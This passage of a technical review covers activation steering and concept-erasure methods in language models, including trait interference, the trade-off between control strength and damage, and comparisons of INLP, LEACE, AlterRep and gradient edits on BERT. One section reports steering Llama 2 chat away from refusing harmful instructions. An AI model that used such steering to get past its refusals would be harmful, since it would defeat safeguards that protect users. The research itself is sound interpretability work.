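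In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) ran the most direct test of whether orthogonal vectors are enough to prevent interference. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct along the Big Five traits, first with the original vectors and then with vectors adjusted until every cosine between them was below 0.00000001. A judge model scored each trait in the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in Llama's scores between steering a trait up and steering it down.

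| Steered trait | Change in that trait, original | Largest change in another trait, original | Change in that trait, orthogonal | Largest change in another trait, orthogonal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 | 2.9 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 | 3.2 | −3.1 |

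The largest side effect averaged 3.1 points in absolute value before the adjustment and 2.9 after it. For Ministral, the average fell from 2.6 to 2.2. Even with orthogonal vectors, steering Llama towards openness changed extraversion by 3.0 points, slightly more than it changed openness. Fluency was also lower than in the group's earlier work with unadjusted vectors. For example, it fell from 5.0 in the earlier work to about 4.4 when openness was steered up, and from 3.8 to 2.8 when openness was steered down.

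The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the later layers, so they may not cause all of the interference. Bhandari and colleagues made the new vectors orthogonal to each other, not to the other traits' original directions. If two vectors start with a cosine of 0.68, as openness and extraversion did in the group's earlier paper, the adjustment turns each away from the other by 21.5 degrees. The new openness vector then still has a cosine of 0.37 with the original extraversion direction, so some of the interference may come from this remaining overlap.

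Another of their variants gives some evidence for this. It handles the traits one at a time, making each vector orthogonal to the original directions of the traits before it. With this variant, steering agreeableness in Llama changed neuroticism by 1.0 point instead of 3.1, and still changed agreeableness by 2.7. But it also reversed the effect of two other vectors, so it is not a good solution. The judge may also have contributed to the measured side effects, since it could give a warm and lively reply high marks for several traits at once.

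*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* similarly found that removing the overlap between trait vectors made almost no difference to what the models wrote. But its Big Five vectors were nearly orthogonal to begin with, so there was little overlap to remove. This differs from the 0.68 above, which suggests that the measured overlap depends heavily on how researchers build the vectors. Across a much wider range of behaviours, Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so a low cosine similarity is poor evidence that an edit will leave other behaviours alone.

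### Hidden states outside the normal range

Training adjusts each layer to the hidden states that the model normally produces. A large steering vector can push hidden states outside that range, where training has not determined what the later layers do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers this as one hypothesis for why steered models write incoherent text. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds it into a mathematical model by assuming that a language model's abilities decline as its hidden states leave the normal range. The idea is plausible and popular, but neither paper establishes it.

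The normal range of hidden states is narrow in at least one respect, their length. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the lengths of hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B for 5,918 pairs of questions and answers. After the first three layers, the standard deviation at each layer was between 1.7% and 8.0% of the average length. Adding a vector that is half as long as the hidden state and at right angles to it makes the state 12% longer, or 1.5 to 7 standard deviations, depending on the layer.

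Restoring the original length after the edit is easy, but it isn't enough. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that two methods that both preserve length affected text quality differently. It also found that ordinary steering makes hidden states only slightly longer at low and moderate strengths, so length can't be the main problem there.

The path of the edit also matters. For example, when a model answers questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", its hidden states for the seven days might lie around a ring. If they do, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts through the inside of the ring, where no normal state lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight-line steering with steering along a curve fitted to the normal states. In all four settings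 tested, the curved path moved the output smoothly from one concept to the next, and the outputs looked more like those of the unsteered model. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) ran a similar comparison on a model's predictions for distributions with different averages. Straight-line steering produced predictions far from any of the distributions, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

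These results come from concepts with an obvious order, such as days and numbers, and it is less clear what the equivalent curve would be for politeness. There is also evidence that damage can occur inside the normal range. *The Halt Vector* (2026) trained several adapters, small additions to a model, to reproduce the effect of a steering vector, then measured how far hidden states drifted in unintended directions. It used a limit that 1% of the original model's tokens exceed. At most 1.1% of tokens exceeded it in every adapter but one, which had 4.0%. Adapters with more drift still tended to do more damage. Leaving the normal range probably makes side effects worse, and it is one reason damage grows with strength, but it can't account for all the side effects.

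Whether a method can avoid this problem depends on the goal. Sentences with plural subjects are common, so an edit from singular to plural can target hidden states that the model normally produces. Concept removal has no such target, and neither does an edit that pushes a trait further than any text in the training data does.

### Properties that belong together

Some properties are linked by what they mean, so no steering method can change one without changing the other. A reply that switches from English to French is no longer in English, and a much shorter reply has to leave out some detail. Ong and colleagues found that a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies accounted for about 64% of the variation in their side effects. Some of that must come from links in meaning, since explaining something in depth takes more text.

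Other links are learned rather than logically necessary. A disagreeable person can be very conscientious, but a model may have learned from human writing that the two traits seldom go together. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering one Big Five trait also moved others, as one would expect, since the traits are correlated in people. But the match with human data was rough. A standard theory groups the five traits into two clusters, and only 46% of the tested cases had the signs (positive or negative) that it predicts. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together as predicted in ten models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness did so in only one. Models have evidently picked up some human associations and some of their own.

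A better method could in principle separate traits that usually occur together, because text by disagreeable but conscientious people exists and the model produces some hidden state when it reads it. Subtracting one trait's direction from the other's may not produce that state. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* found that making the trait vectors fully orthogonal weakened its steering, and suggests that the part the vectors shared had kept the edited hidden states within the model's normal range, so removing it pushed them outside. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. If it is right, reducing the overlap between vectors makes it harder to stay within the normal range, especially for traits that rarely occur apart.

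## How does the damage grow with intervention strength?

At low strengths, the effect on the target property grows roughly in proportion to the strength, while the average damage to unrelated abilities grows with its square. Doubling a small strength therefore doubles the benefit and quadruples the damage, but the damage starts so low that the increase is often still worthwhile. At high strengths, the target property stops responding and the text becomes incoherent. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derived the linear gain and the quadratic damage as mathematical bounds in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*.

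### A lower bound on the target

Wolf and colleagues score an answer +1 if it shows the wanted behaviour and −1 if it doesn't. The behaviour score B is the average, which equals the probability of a good answer minus the probability of a bad one. Their first theorem guarantees a minimum score at intervention strength r:

B(r) ≥ tanh(k × r + arctanh(B₀))

B₀ is the score without steering. The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, and arctanh is its inverse, so the formula gives B₀ when r is 0. The margin coefficient k depends on two quantities, λ and Δ. λ is how far the last hidden state moves for each unit of strength. Δ is the margin, which is how much more each unit of that movement favours any good answer over any bad one. (The theorem as stated has k = Δλ, but the proof in the appendix arrives at half of that. The examples below simply set k to 0.5.)

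The key assumption is a positive margin, which means that steering separates every good answer from every bad one. This is plausible because steering vectors usually come from the difference between good and bad examples. A second version of the theorem allows some misclassified answers, as long as they are improbable and the strength isn't too large. Both versions also assume that the last hidden state moves in proportion to the strength, which Wolf and colleagues found to be roughly true at low strengths.

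The curve is S-shaped because steering multiplies the odds of a good answer. Suppose B₀ is −0.5, so good answers have a probability of 0.25 and bad ones 0.75, which gives odds of 1 to 3. With k = 0.5, a strength of 2.5 multiplies those odds by at least e^2.5, or about 12. The odds are then about 4 to 1, so good answers have a probability of 0.80 and the score is 0.60. Multiplying the odds by 12 again would raise the score much less, because most of the probability is already on good answers.

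How fast the bound rises depends heavily on the starting score. From −0.5, it at first rises by about 0.375 per unit of strength. From −0.99, it at first rises by only 0.01 per unit, and it doesn't reach zero until a strength of 5.3. Behaviours that the model almost never shows therefore need a much stronger intervention before any effect is visible.

### An upper bound on everything else

The second theorem concerns questions that have nothing to do with the steered behaviour. Wolf and colleagues define helpfulness as the probability P of the correct answer, and they bound it from above:

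P(r) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × α(1 − ε) × (1 + c²r²/2))

P₀ is the probability of the correct answer without steering. The noise coefficient is c = λσβ, where λ is defined as before. Steering adds noise to the scores of possible answers; σ is the standard deviation of that noise, and β reflects how it averages out over the wrong answers. The theorem considers only the T most likely tokens, and ε is the total probability of the rest. α measures how evenly the wrong answers split between those the noise favours over the correct answer and those it doesn't.

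The assumption is that steering acts as random noise on unrelated questions, favouring neither correct nor incorrect answers. Wolf and colleagues checked this on the ten most likely tokens for a set of knowledge questions. The changes in score relative to the correct answer were approximately normally distributed, and their spread grew in proportion to the steering strength. This supports the assumption for factual questions, but side effects on a model's style and behaviour seem to be more structured.

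The damage grows quadratically with intervention strength because small random pushes mostly cancel. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 and two wrong answers have 0.05 each. Noise of size x multiplies the weight of one wrong answer, relative to the correct one, by e^x and the weight of the other by e^−x. Their total weight changes from 0.05 × 2 to 0.05 × (e^x + e^−x), which is roughly 0.05 × (2 + x²) when x is small because the terms proportional to x cancel.

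The noise can also favor the correct answer over all the others, which raises accuracy on that question. The bound therefore holds only with probability 1 − 2/T, which is 80% for ten candidate tokens but only 50% for a multiple-choice question with four options. At very high strengths, the bound falls to zero, while average accuracy on a test with N options should approach 1/N, the same as guessing.

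### Both bounds at once

The table uses k = 0.5 and a starting score of −0.5 for the target, and c = 0.3 and a starting accuracy of 0.9 for the unrelated questions. It also sets α = 1 and ε = 0.

| Strength | Behaviour score is at least | Accuracy is at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Increasing the intervention strength from 0 to 2.5 raises the behaviour bound by 1.10 and lowers the accuracy bound by about 0.02. Increasing it from 2.5 to 5 raises the behaviour bound by another 0.36 and lowers the accuracy bound by another 0.07. From 5 to 10, the behaviour bound rises by only 0.04, while the accuracy bound falls by 0.19. Given these results, a developer would probably choose a strength between 2.5 and 5.

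Setting α to 1 is an idealisation, because α in the proof is the smaller group's share of the wrong answers' probability and can't exceed 0.5. The curve for α = 1 is still valid if the noise favours wrong answers that hold exactly half of that probability and disfavours the rest equally strongly, as in the example with two wrong answers. With α = 0.5, the accuracy bound starts at 0.95 and doesn't fall below the original 0.90 until a strength of 4.7. Below that strength, the theorem doesn't rule out steering with no loss of accuracy.

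Small losses per token also add up over a long answer. Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem by applying it at every token. If a correct answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of 0.37. With the noise coefficient from the table, a strength of 5 lowers the bound on each token's probability only to 0.979, but lowers the bound for the whole answer to 0.12. This exaggerates the loss, because real answers can usually be correct in more than one wording. Still, it suggests that multiple-choice tests understate the damage to long outputs such as computer programs.

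### What the theorems do not prove

The second theorem assumes that steering disturbs unrelated questions and shows how fast the disturbance grows. The two theorems therefore don't prove that every steering method must give up some helpfulness to gain control of a behaviour. If a method had zero noise on unrelated questions, c would be 0 and the bound would stay flat at every strength. The same would be true of a method that switched off on questions unrelated to the target.

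The bounds are also a minimum for the target and a maximum for helpfulness, so actual steering could do much better than the table shows on the target and much worse on accuracy. Wolf and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights in many small steps, need not add the same random noise to other abilities.

### Tests on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They steered the base version towards refusing harmful instructions and disagreeing with racist statements, and they steered the chat version, which already did both, in the opposite direction. They computed each steering vector from 128 pairs of contrasting texts and measured behaviour on 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements.

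In all four cases, the behaviour score followed an S-shaped curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to change its sign. Unrelated abilities were tested with questions on international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The probability of the correct answer was highest near zero strength and fell along a rough parabola on both sides, but it hadn't fallen very far at 2.5. Scores on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, also peaked near zero and declined in the same way. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

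These tests show the predicted shapes, but they are weaker evidence for the mechanism. Fitting curves to the behaviour scores gave a margin coefficient between 0.5 and 3, whereas direct estimates from the model's internals were between 0.1 and 0.4. The scores therefore rose several times faster than the measured margin guarantees, which is consistent with a lower bound but means that the theory didn't predict the speed. The direct estimates also overestimate the margin, since they use the average distance between good and bad answers, while the theorem uses the smallest. The two methods agreed better on the noise coefficient, which was 0.33 to 0.66 from the fitted curves and 0.1 to 0.4 from direct measurement.

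The smooth curve for harmful instructions also has a different cause from the theorem's. The model always output its most likely next token, so its response to any one instruction flipped abruptly between refusal and compliance. The average rose gradually only because responses to different instructions flipped at different strengths. A user with a single request may therefore see no gradual change.

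### Why the target stops responding

A probability can't exceed 1, so some levelling off is inevitable. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as the strength goes to infinity, a model's predictions depend only on the steering vector. This is another reason for the levelling off, and it also explains why very strong steering makes a model ignore its prompt.

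The damage grows because models rescale hidden states to a standard length, so a long steering vector shrinks everything else in them. A vector five times as long as the hidden state, and at right angles to it, leaves the original content at about 20% of its strength, and one ten times as long leaves about 10%. Beyond that point, a longer vector barely strengthens the target because the steering vector already makes up nearly all of the state.

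When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards joy at an extreme strength of 200, the model's top predictions included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". For evil, they included "murderous" and "terror". These words fit the concept, but the model would give them high probability after any prompt.

As the strength increases, most words rise in probability and then fall. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, words unrelated to the target peak earlier than related ones, while a handful of words keep rising and eventually take nearly all the probability. Within an intermediate range of strengths, the target is therefore already prominent and the model still has a reasonable choice of words. This range depends on the prompt, so a single strength will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

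They also derived the cost in a different way from Wolf and colleagues. They measure it by cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. For small strengths:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × V × strength²

V measures how unevenly steering changes the scores of the words that the model considers likely. If steering raised the scores of all words equally, V would be 0 and the predictions wouldn't change. There is no term proportional to the strength because the theory assumes a perfectly trained model, whose loss is already at its minimum, where the slope is zero. Real models aren't optimal for every task, which could explain the small gains on unrelated tests that some studies report at low strengths.

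In experiments on eleven models, from 9 million to 8 billion parameters, cross-entropy on ordinary web text was indeed U-shaped around a steering strength of zero. At high strengths it flattened, because predictions that no longer depend on the prompt can't get much worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always hurts overall performance. That conclusion needs qualifying, because the intended effect can also raise cross-entropy. Most web text isn't joyful, so even a perfectly selective edit that made a model more joyful would make it worse at predicting web text.

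*Why Steering Works* found similar curves using separate measures for the two sides of the trade-off. It compared pairs of answers that differ only in the target, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. The model's preference for one over the other, measured as the logarithm of their odds, grew linearly with strength at first, then bent and levelled off. The combined probability of the two answers, which the paper used to measure the model's ability to do the task at all, was highest near zero strength and declined from there. Small trained additions to the weights and direct edits of the weights produced the same shapes, so the pattern isn't peculiar to steering vectors. The paper's equations usually fit the data with R² above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the equation for preference has nine adjustable parameters, so the good fit is only weak evidence that the paper's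 explanation is right.

### When the text breaks down

As steering strength increases in free-form writing, the target behaviour often eventually declines rather than levelling off. Bas and Novak (2025) tested this on 50 behaviours in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, later retitled *What Can We Actually Steer?* The behaviours fell into five groups: personality traits, personas such as a pirate or a vegan, public figures such as Marie Curie, formatting and style, and misaligned behaviours such as deception. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20. They built each vector from five prompts that encouraged the behaviour and five that discouraged it or were neutral, each combined with 20 questions. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

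As steering strength increased, the target score rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and were close to zero at the highest strengths. A few behaviours, mostly to do with formatting, benefited from stronger steering. Across all the trials, steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead.

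The decline is unsurprising, since a reply has to make some sense before it can sound like a pirate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly saw the target rise and level off instead, probably in part because of how their judge model scored replies. Its instructions were to count any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a model repeating "laughter" would pass as joyful. For the concept of evil, the judge initially also counted words such as "cold" and "sad", which produced a false early peak that mostly disappeared with stricter instructions. Whether a target curve flattens or falls can therefore depend on how coherent a reply must be to count.

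Two smaller studies from November 2026 also found that text quality suffers at the strengths that give the most control. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven different modes of question. Scores for the intended mode rose with strength while fluency and formatting got worse, and the highest score exceeded 0.9 for four modes but reached only 0.6 to 0.7 for the other three. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered prose between calm and storm, trying 224 combinations of vector and strength, with the added vector 5% to 50% as long as the hidden state. Control was best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, where coherence had already declined. Turning calm prose stormy was easier than the reverse, so a suitable strength in one direction may be too weak in the other.

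With more training examples, the breakdown seems to start at a higher strength. For the vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while those built from a hundred or more examples kept improving at higher ones. This makes sense if random error in the steering vector causes part of the damage. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a vector built from 100 examples has about a third as much error as one built from 10. At the same strength, more of its push goes in the intended direction.

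### Properties that more strength doesn't help

Some targets barely respond to steering at any strength. Public figures did worst in Bas and Novak's experiments, with an average target score of 51.4 for steering and 89.1 for prompting the same model. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life, which would explain the result for public figures. However, they tested only one layer of one fairly small model, and another layer might have worked better.

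The rest of the paper's ranking is harder to rely on. The paper describes personas as having some of the highest peaks in the strength sweep and personality traits as having lower ones, but its summary of average scores puts personality traits first and personas far behind, at 67.1. It doesn't explain the difference. Its finding that hallucination is among the easiest behaviours to amplify may also be flawed, because a model whose text is breaking down will probably say false things, and a judge could count that as successful steering.

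Steering can also push individual replies the wrong way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured how steering changed a model's preference between two answers, one that showed the target behaviour and one that didn't. Depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector, 29% to 43% of all samples moved away from the target behaviour. In the six datasets that responded worst, about half did. If a vector has the wrong effect on a prompt, a higher strength may well make the error larger.

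Bas and Novak found no relationship between how far apart a behaviour's positive and negative examples are and how well steering works on it. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between this separation and the average target score was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, it isn't entirely clear what they measured, because the paper describes the separation once as a difference between hidden states and once as a difference in how strongly the example texts expressed the trait.

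Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, got a very different result by comparing the separation with the spread within each group. They divided the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance of the positive and negative examples. Suppose one behaviour has averages 4 apart, with a standard deviation of 8 in each group, and another has averages 2 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. The first has the larger raw separation, but its ratio is 0.125, compared with 8 for the second. The first behaviour's groups overlap heavily, and the difference between their averages may be largely due to chance.

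Across 38 datasets and six models, this ratio correlated at 0.69 to 0.82 with how fast the model's preference for the target answer grew with steering strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* likewise found that steering had larger effects, and fewer reversed ones, when the two groups overlapped less along the steering direction. The better explanation for the conflict is probably that raw distance is a poor measure, especially since random error in small samples inflates it. But the studies also measured different outcomes. Bhattarai and Alhanai looked only at multiple-choice answers, whereas Bas and Novak judged whole replies, in which incoherent text lowers the score. Bhattarai and Alhanai themselves raise the possibility that a behaviour could respond quickly to steering in a multiple-choice test even though its text breaks down early.

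## How do methods for flipping or removing a single property compare?

Methods that switch a property to another value score well above methods that erase it. In Canby and colleagues' experiment on BERT, the best flipping method had a reliability of 0.83 at the last layer, and the best removal method had 0.46. Part of that gap probably arises because removal is hard to score fairly. HDMI, a newer flipping method, scored clearly higher than the methods it was compared with on Wikipedia sentences with Llama 3 8B, but lower than at least one of them on several other tests. It also uses information about each sentence that the other methods don't get.

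### Removing a property: INLP, RLACE and LEACE

INLP, the method behind the amnesic probing experiments, works in rounds. It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, takes the direction w that the classifier relies on (scaled to length 1), and deletes it from every hidden state:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

It then trains a new classifier on the edited states and deletes that classifier's direction too. The strength setting is the rank r, which equals the number of rounds for a property with two values. Each round removes one dimension from the hidden states.

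A simple example shows why one round of removal is rarely enough. Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. Half the subjects are plural, with an average state of (1, 1), and the singular ones average (−1, −1). Within each group the coordinates vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The best linear classifier gives the first coordinate four times the weight of the second because it varies less, so the classifier's direction is (4, 1). Deleting that direction moves the plural average to (−0.18, 0.71) and the singular average to (0.18, −0.71). The averages still differ, so a new classifier can partly separate the groups. A second round would finish the removal, but it would also delete everything else, because the states have only two dimensions.

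RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) looks for all r directions to delete at once, using two opposing programs. One trains a linear classifier on what remains after the deletion, and the other adjusts the r directions to make the classifier's errors as large as possible. In the example, with r = 1, the best direction to delete is (1, 1), which joins the two averages. Deleting it moves both averages to (0, 0) and leaves one dimension intact, whereas INLP had to delete two directions to remove the same property.

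LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the averages equal, but with the smallest possible change to the hidden states, measured by the average squared distance they move. For a property with two values, the formula is

h′ = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] × d

Here d is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The fraction measures how far a state leans towards one value, using the direction that detects the property best. The edit moves the state along d, which is usually a different direction. In the example, LEACE subtracts (4h₁ + h₂)/5 from both coordinates. Both averages end up at (0, 0) again, but the edit moves states by an average squared distance of 3.6, compared with 4.5 for deleting (1, 1).

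Standard LEACE has no strength setting, although one could subtract only a fraction of the correction. It guarantees only that no linear classifier can detect the property. A nonlinear classifier might still tell plural states from singular ones after LEACE has made their averages equal, for instance if the plural states were more spread out.

Canby and colleagues tested INLP and RLACE but not LEACE, so LEACE has no comparable scores for completeness and selectivity. The best evidence for it comes from *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025). INLP makes random changes to hidden states along with the intended ones. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that LEACE and mean projection, which deletes d, remove information in a more targeted way. This should improve selectivity, but it doesn't make the edited hidden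 state any more like one the model normally produces.

### Flipping a property: AlterRep, FGSM and PGD

AlterRep starts by running INLP and saving the classifiers' directions. Like INLP, it deletes the hidden state's component along each direction, but it then adds a new component on the side of the wanted value. If each w points towards "plural", a flip to plural is

h′ = (h after INLP) + α × Σ |w · h| w

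where the sum runs over the saved directions. (The preprint's formula ends in h instead of w, which must be a misprint, since adding multiples of h would not move it across the classifiers' boundaries.) The strength α controls how far past each boundary the state ends up. With α = 1, it is as far into plural territory as it was into singular territory before. In the example above, the average singular state (−1, −1) becomes (1, 1), which is exactly the plural average. With α = 0.1 it becomes (0.1, 0.1).

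FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) and PGD (projected gradient descent) come from research on fooling image classifiers with small changes to the pixels. Here they change a hidden state so that a probe, in this case a small neural network, reads the wanted value. FGSM takes one step. It calculates, for each coordinate of the hidden state, whether an increase would make the wanted value more or less likely according to the probe, and then moves every coordinate by the same amount ε in the helpful direction:

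h′ = h − ε × sign(gradient of the probe's loss for the wanted value)

PGD takes many smaller steps (40 in Canby and colleagues' version) and recalculates the gradient at each one, so it can follow a curved boundary. After each step, it pulls any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its starting value back to that limit. Canby and colleagues also tried AutoAttack, which combines several attacks of this kind.

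A small ε can still produce a large edit. BERT's hidden states have 768 coordinates, so moving each by 0.112 moves the whole state by 0.112 × √768, or about 3.1. FGSM also moves every coordinate by the same amount, regardless of how much it affects the probe. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, the FGSM step has a cosine of only about 0.80 with the gradient, so over a third of its squared length is in directions that don't help.

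### Results at BERT's last layer

In the task with the boy and the keys, each edit should change the subject's grammatical number and leave the neighbouring noun's number unchanged. The test set has about 305,000 Wikipedia sentences, but the selectivity scores depend on only about 50,000 that have a neighbouring noun in the right place.

Canby and colleagues tried many strengths for each method, including 29 values of ε from 0.005 to 5 and ranks up to 40. The table gives the scores from the February 2025 preprint at the strength with the highest reliability.

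| Method | Type | Best strength | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlterRep | Linear flip | α = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear flip | ε = 0.112 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear flip | ε = 0.112 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear flip | ε = 0.112 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | r = 8 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
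| RLACE | Linear removal | r = 33 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

(The preprint's discussion puts INLP's completeness at 0.35, but only 0.33 fits its reliability score.)

The gradient methods could also reach nearly perfect completeness at higher strengths, but their selectivity fell even further below AlterRep's. The removal methods did not reach high completeness at any rank. RLACE did best at rank 33, which is surprising for a method designed to delete as few directions as possible. But its scores fluctuated at high ranks, so the exact rank is probably not meaningful.

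It is also odd that FGSM beat PGD, since PGD is usually better at changing the output of the probe it attacks. One possible reason is that PGD's 40 steps fit quirks of that probe that the validation probe doesn't share.

An edit could get a high selectivity score even if it erased the neighbouring noun's number, because 81.5% of these nouns in the test set are singular. Suppose the validation probe was correct and fully confident before the edit, and classified every noun as singular afterwards. Selectivity would then be 1 for singular nouns and 0 for plural ones, for an average of 0.815, which is higher than any score in the table. The average would be somewhat lower with a less confident probe, but AlterRep's 0.72 still doesn't show that most of the information about "keys" survived. Separate scores for singular and plural nouns would show whether it did.

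The gradient methods clearly damaged information about the noun they were meant to leave alone. An edit that left the probe completely undecided about that noun's grammatical number would have a selectivity of at least 0.5, so FGSM's 0.40 means it often pushed the number towards the opposite value. This is likely because Canby and colleagues deliberately left the two nouns' numbers correlated in the data for the probes that guide the edits. An edit that makes "boy" look plural to such a probe may also make its neighbour look plural.

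### Did BERT change its verbs?

Canby and colleagues also passed each edited last-layer state to the part of BERT that predicts words. AlterRep lowered accuracy on the verbs from 98.62% to almost zero at most strengths, so BERT predicted the wrong form nearly every time, as it should after a successful flip. The gradient methods could do this only at strengths above their most reliable setting. INLP had a larger effect at its more reliable settings, while RLACE's effect was about the same whether its scores were high or low.

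This is good evidence that the flips do more than fool a probe. A separate validation probe wouldn't be enough to show this, because changes designed to fool one classifier often fool others trained on similar data. BERT's word predictions are a more independent check.

The results are weaker evidence for Canby and colleagues' broader claim that more reliable methods have a larger effect on the model. A perfect flip should lower BERT's accuracy to about 0%, whereas a perfect removal should lower it only to chance, perhaps 50%, so flips would have about twice the effect even if both kinds of method worked equally well. Comparing flips only with flips, and removals only with removals, avoids this problem.

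At the last layer, the probe may also be detecting the verb form BERT is about to predict. The correct verb form almost always matches the subject's number, so a probe for number could score 99% by detecting only the verb form. If so, an edit with perfect completeness has changed the predicted verb form, and it isn't surprising that the verb changes too. Measuring the verbs after edits to earlier layers would be a harder test, because BERT would still have to use the edited number to pick the verb.

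### Earlier layers

Canby and colleagues found that the three gradient methods for flipping a property were all more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE came last in nearly every layer. The best result at any layer came from two nonlinear methods, PGD and FGSM, in layer 4, and it beat AlterRep's 0.83 at the last layer.

Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes number nonlinearly in its early and middle layers and more linearly near the end. Early layers can store information in a complicated form because many nonlinear steps follow, but by the end the information has to be in a form the output step can use. This is plausible, although BERT's word predictor includes a small nonlinear layer, so number doesn't strictly have to be linear even in the last hidden state. If Canby and colleagues are right, the gradient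 methods do badly in late layers because they are more flexible than the task requires and end up changing other things.

The validation probes read the same layer that the edit changes, so a reliability score for layer 4 doesn't include anything that happens in layers 5 to 12. Those later layers could spread the change to other properties or partly undo it. Canby and colleagues measured the effect on verbs only at the last layer, so we don't yet know whether the nonlinear edits in layer 4 are also the best way to change BERT's output.

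The paper's summary of these results changed between versions. In the February 2025 preprint, Canby and colleagues recommend nonlinear edits for early and middle layers and linear ones for late layers. In the abstract of the final version, from December 2025, they instead conclude that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable" than linear ones. The abstract gives no figures and no reason for the change, and it no longer lists the weakness of removal methods among the findings.

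The two summaries may not conflict as much as they seem to. Comparing three nonlinear methods with three linear ones at each of 12 layers gives 108 comparisons. In the preprint, the nonlinear methods lost nine of these to AlterRep, across three layers, and won almost all the rest. One could fairly say they won "almost always", even though AlterRep won clearly at the last layer. Alternatively, new experiments may have reduced or removed AlterRep's lead. Its advantage in late layers is therefore the least certain of the preprint's findings, and a researcher choosing a method for those layers should test both kinds.

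### Why does removal score so low?

INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers and delete the same kind of component from the hidden state, but AlterRep then adds a component on the other side of the classifiers' decision boundaries. Completeness is 0.33 for INLP and 1.00 for AlterRep. The classifiers evidently find directions that matter for number, so INLP's low score must have another cause.

Canby and colleagues' explanation is that the validation probe was never trained on hidden states without grammatical number, so it may be inaccurate on them. After a flip, by contrast, the state should resemble the one for "The boys with the keys [MASK] the door", and the probe was trained on many states like that.

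The scores are consistent with this but can't confirm it. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that, after the edit, the probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 0.83 on average. If that was usually the original value, the information survived and the removal failed. If the probe instead predicted "singular" for nearly every sentence, the information may have been removed and the probe was overconfident. Completeness is the same in both cases, but reporting the probe's accuracy after the edit would distinguish them.

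INLP and RLACE probably leave some information about the property behind, because they remove only what a linear classifier can use. The main validation probes are neural networks, which can also use nonlinear information. Leftover nonlinear information would explain why removal scored higher on completeness with linear validation probes.

It is also much harder to score well on removal than on flipping, because removal has to bring the log-odds close to zero, while a flip only has to push them far enough past it. Suppose the evidence for a singular subject gives log-odds of 5, so the probe assigns "singular" a probability of 0.993. Removing two-thirds of that evidence leaves log-odds of about 1.7 and a probability of 0.84, for a completeness of only 0.32. A flip that moves the log-odds to −5 has a completeness of 0.993, and one that overshoots to −10 scores even higher.

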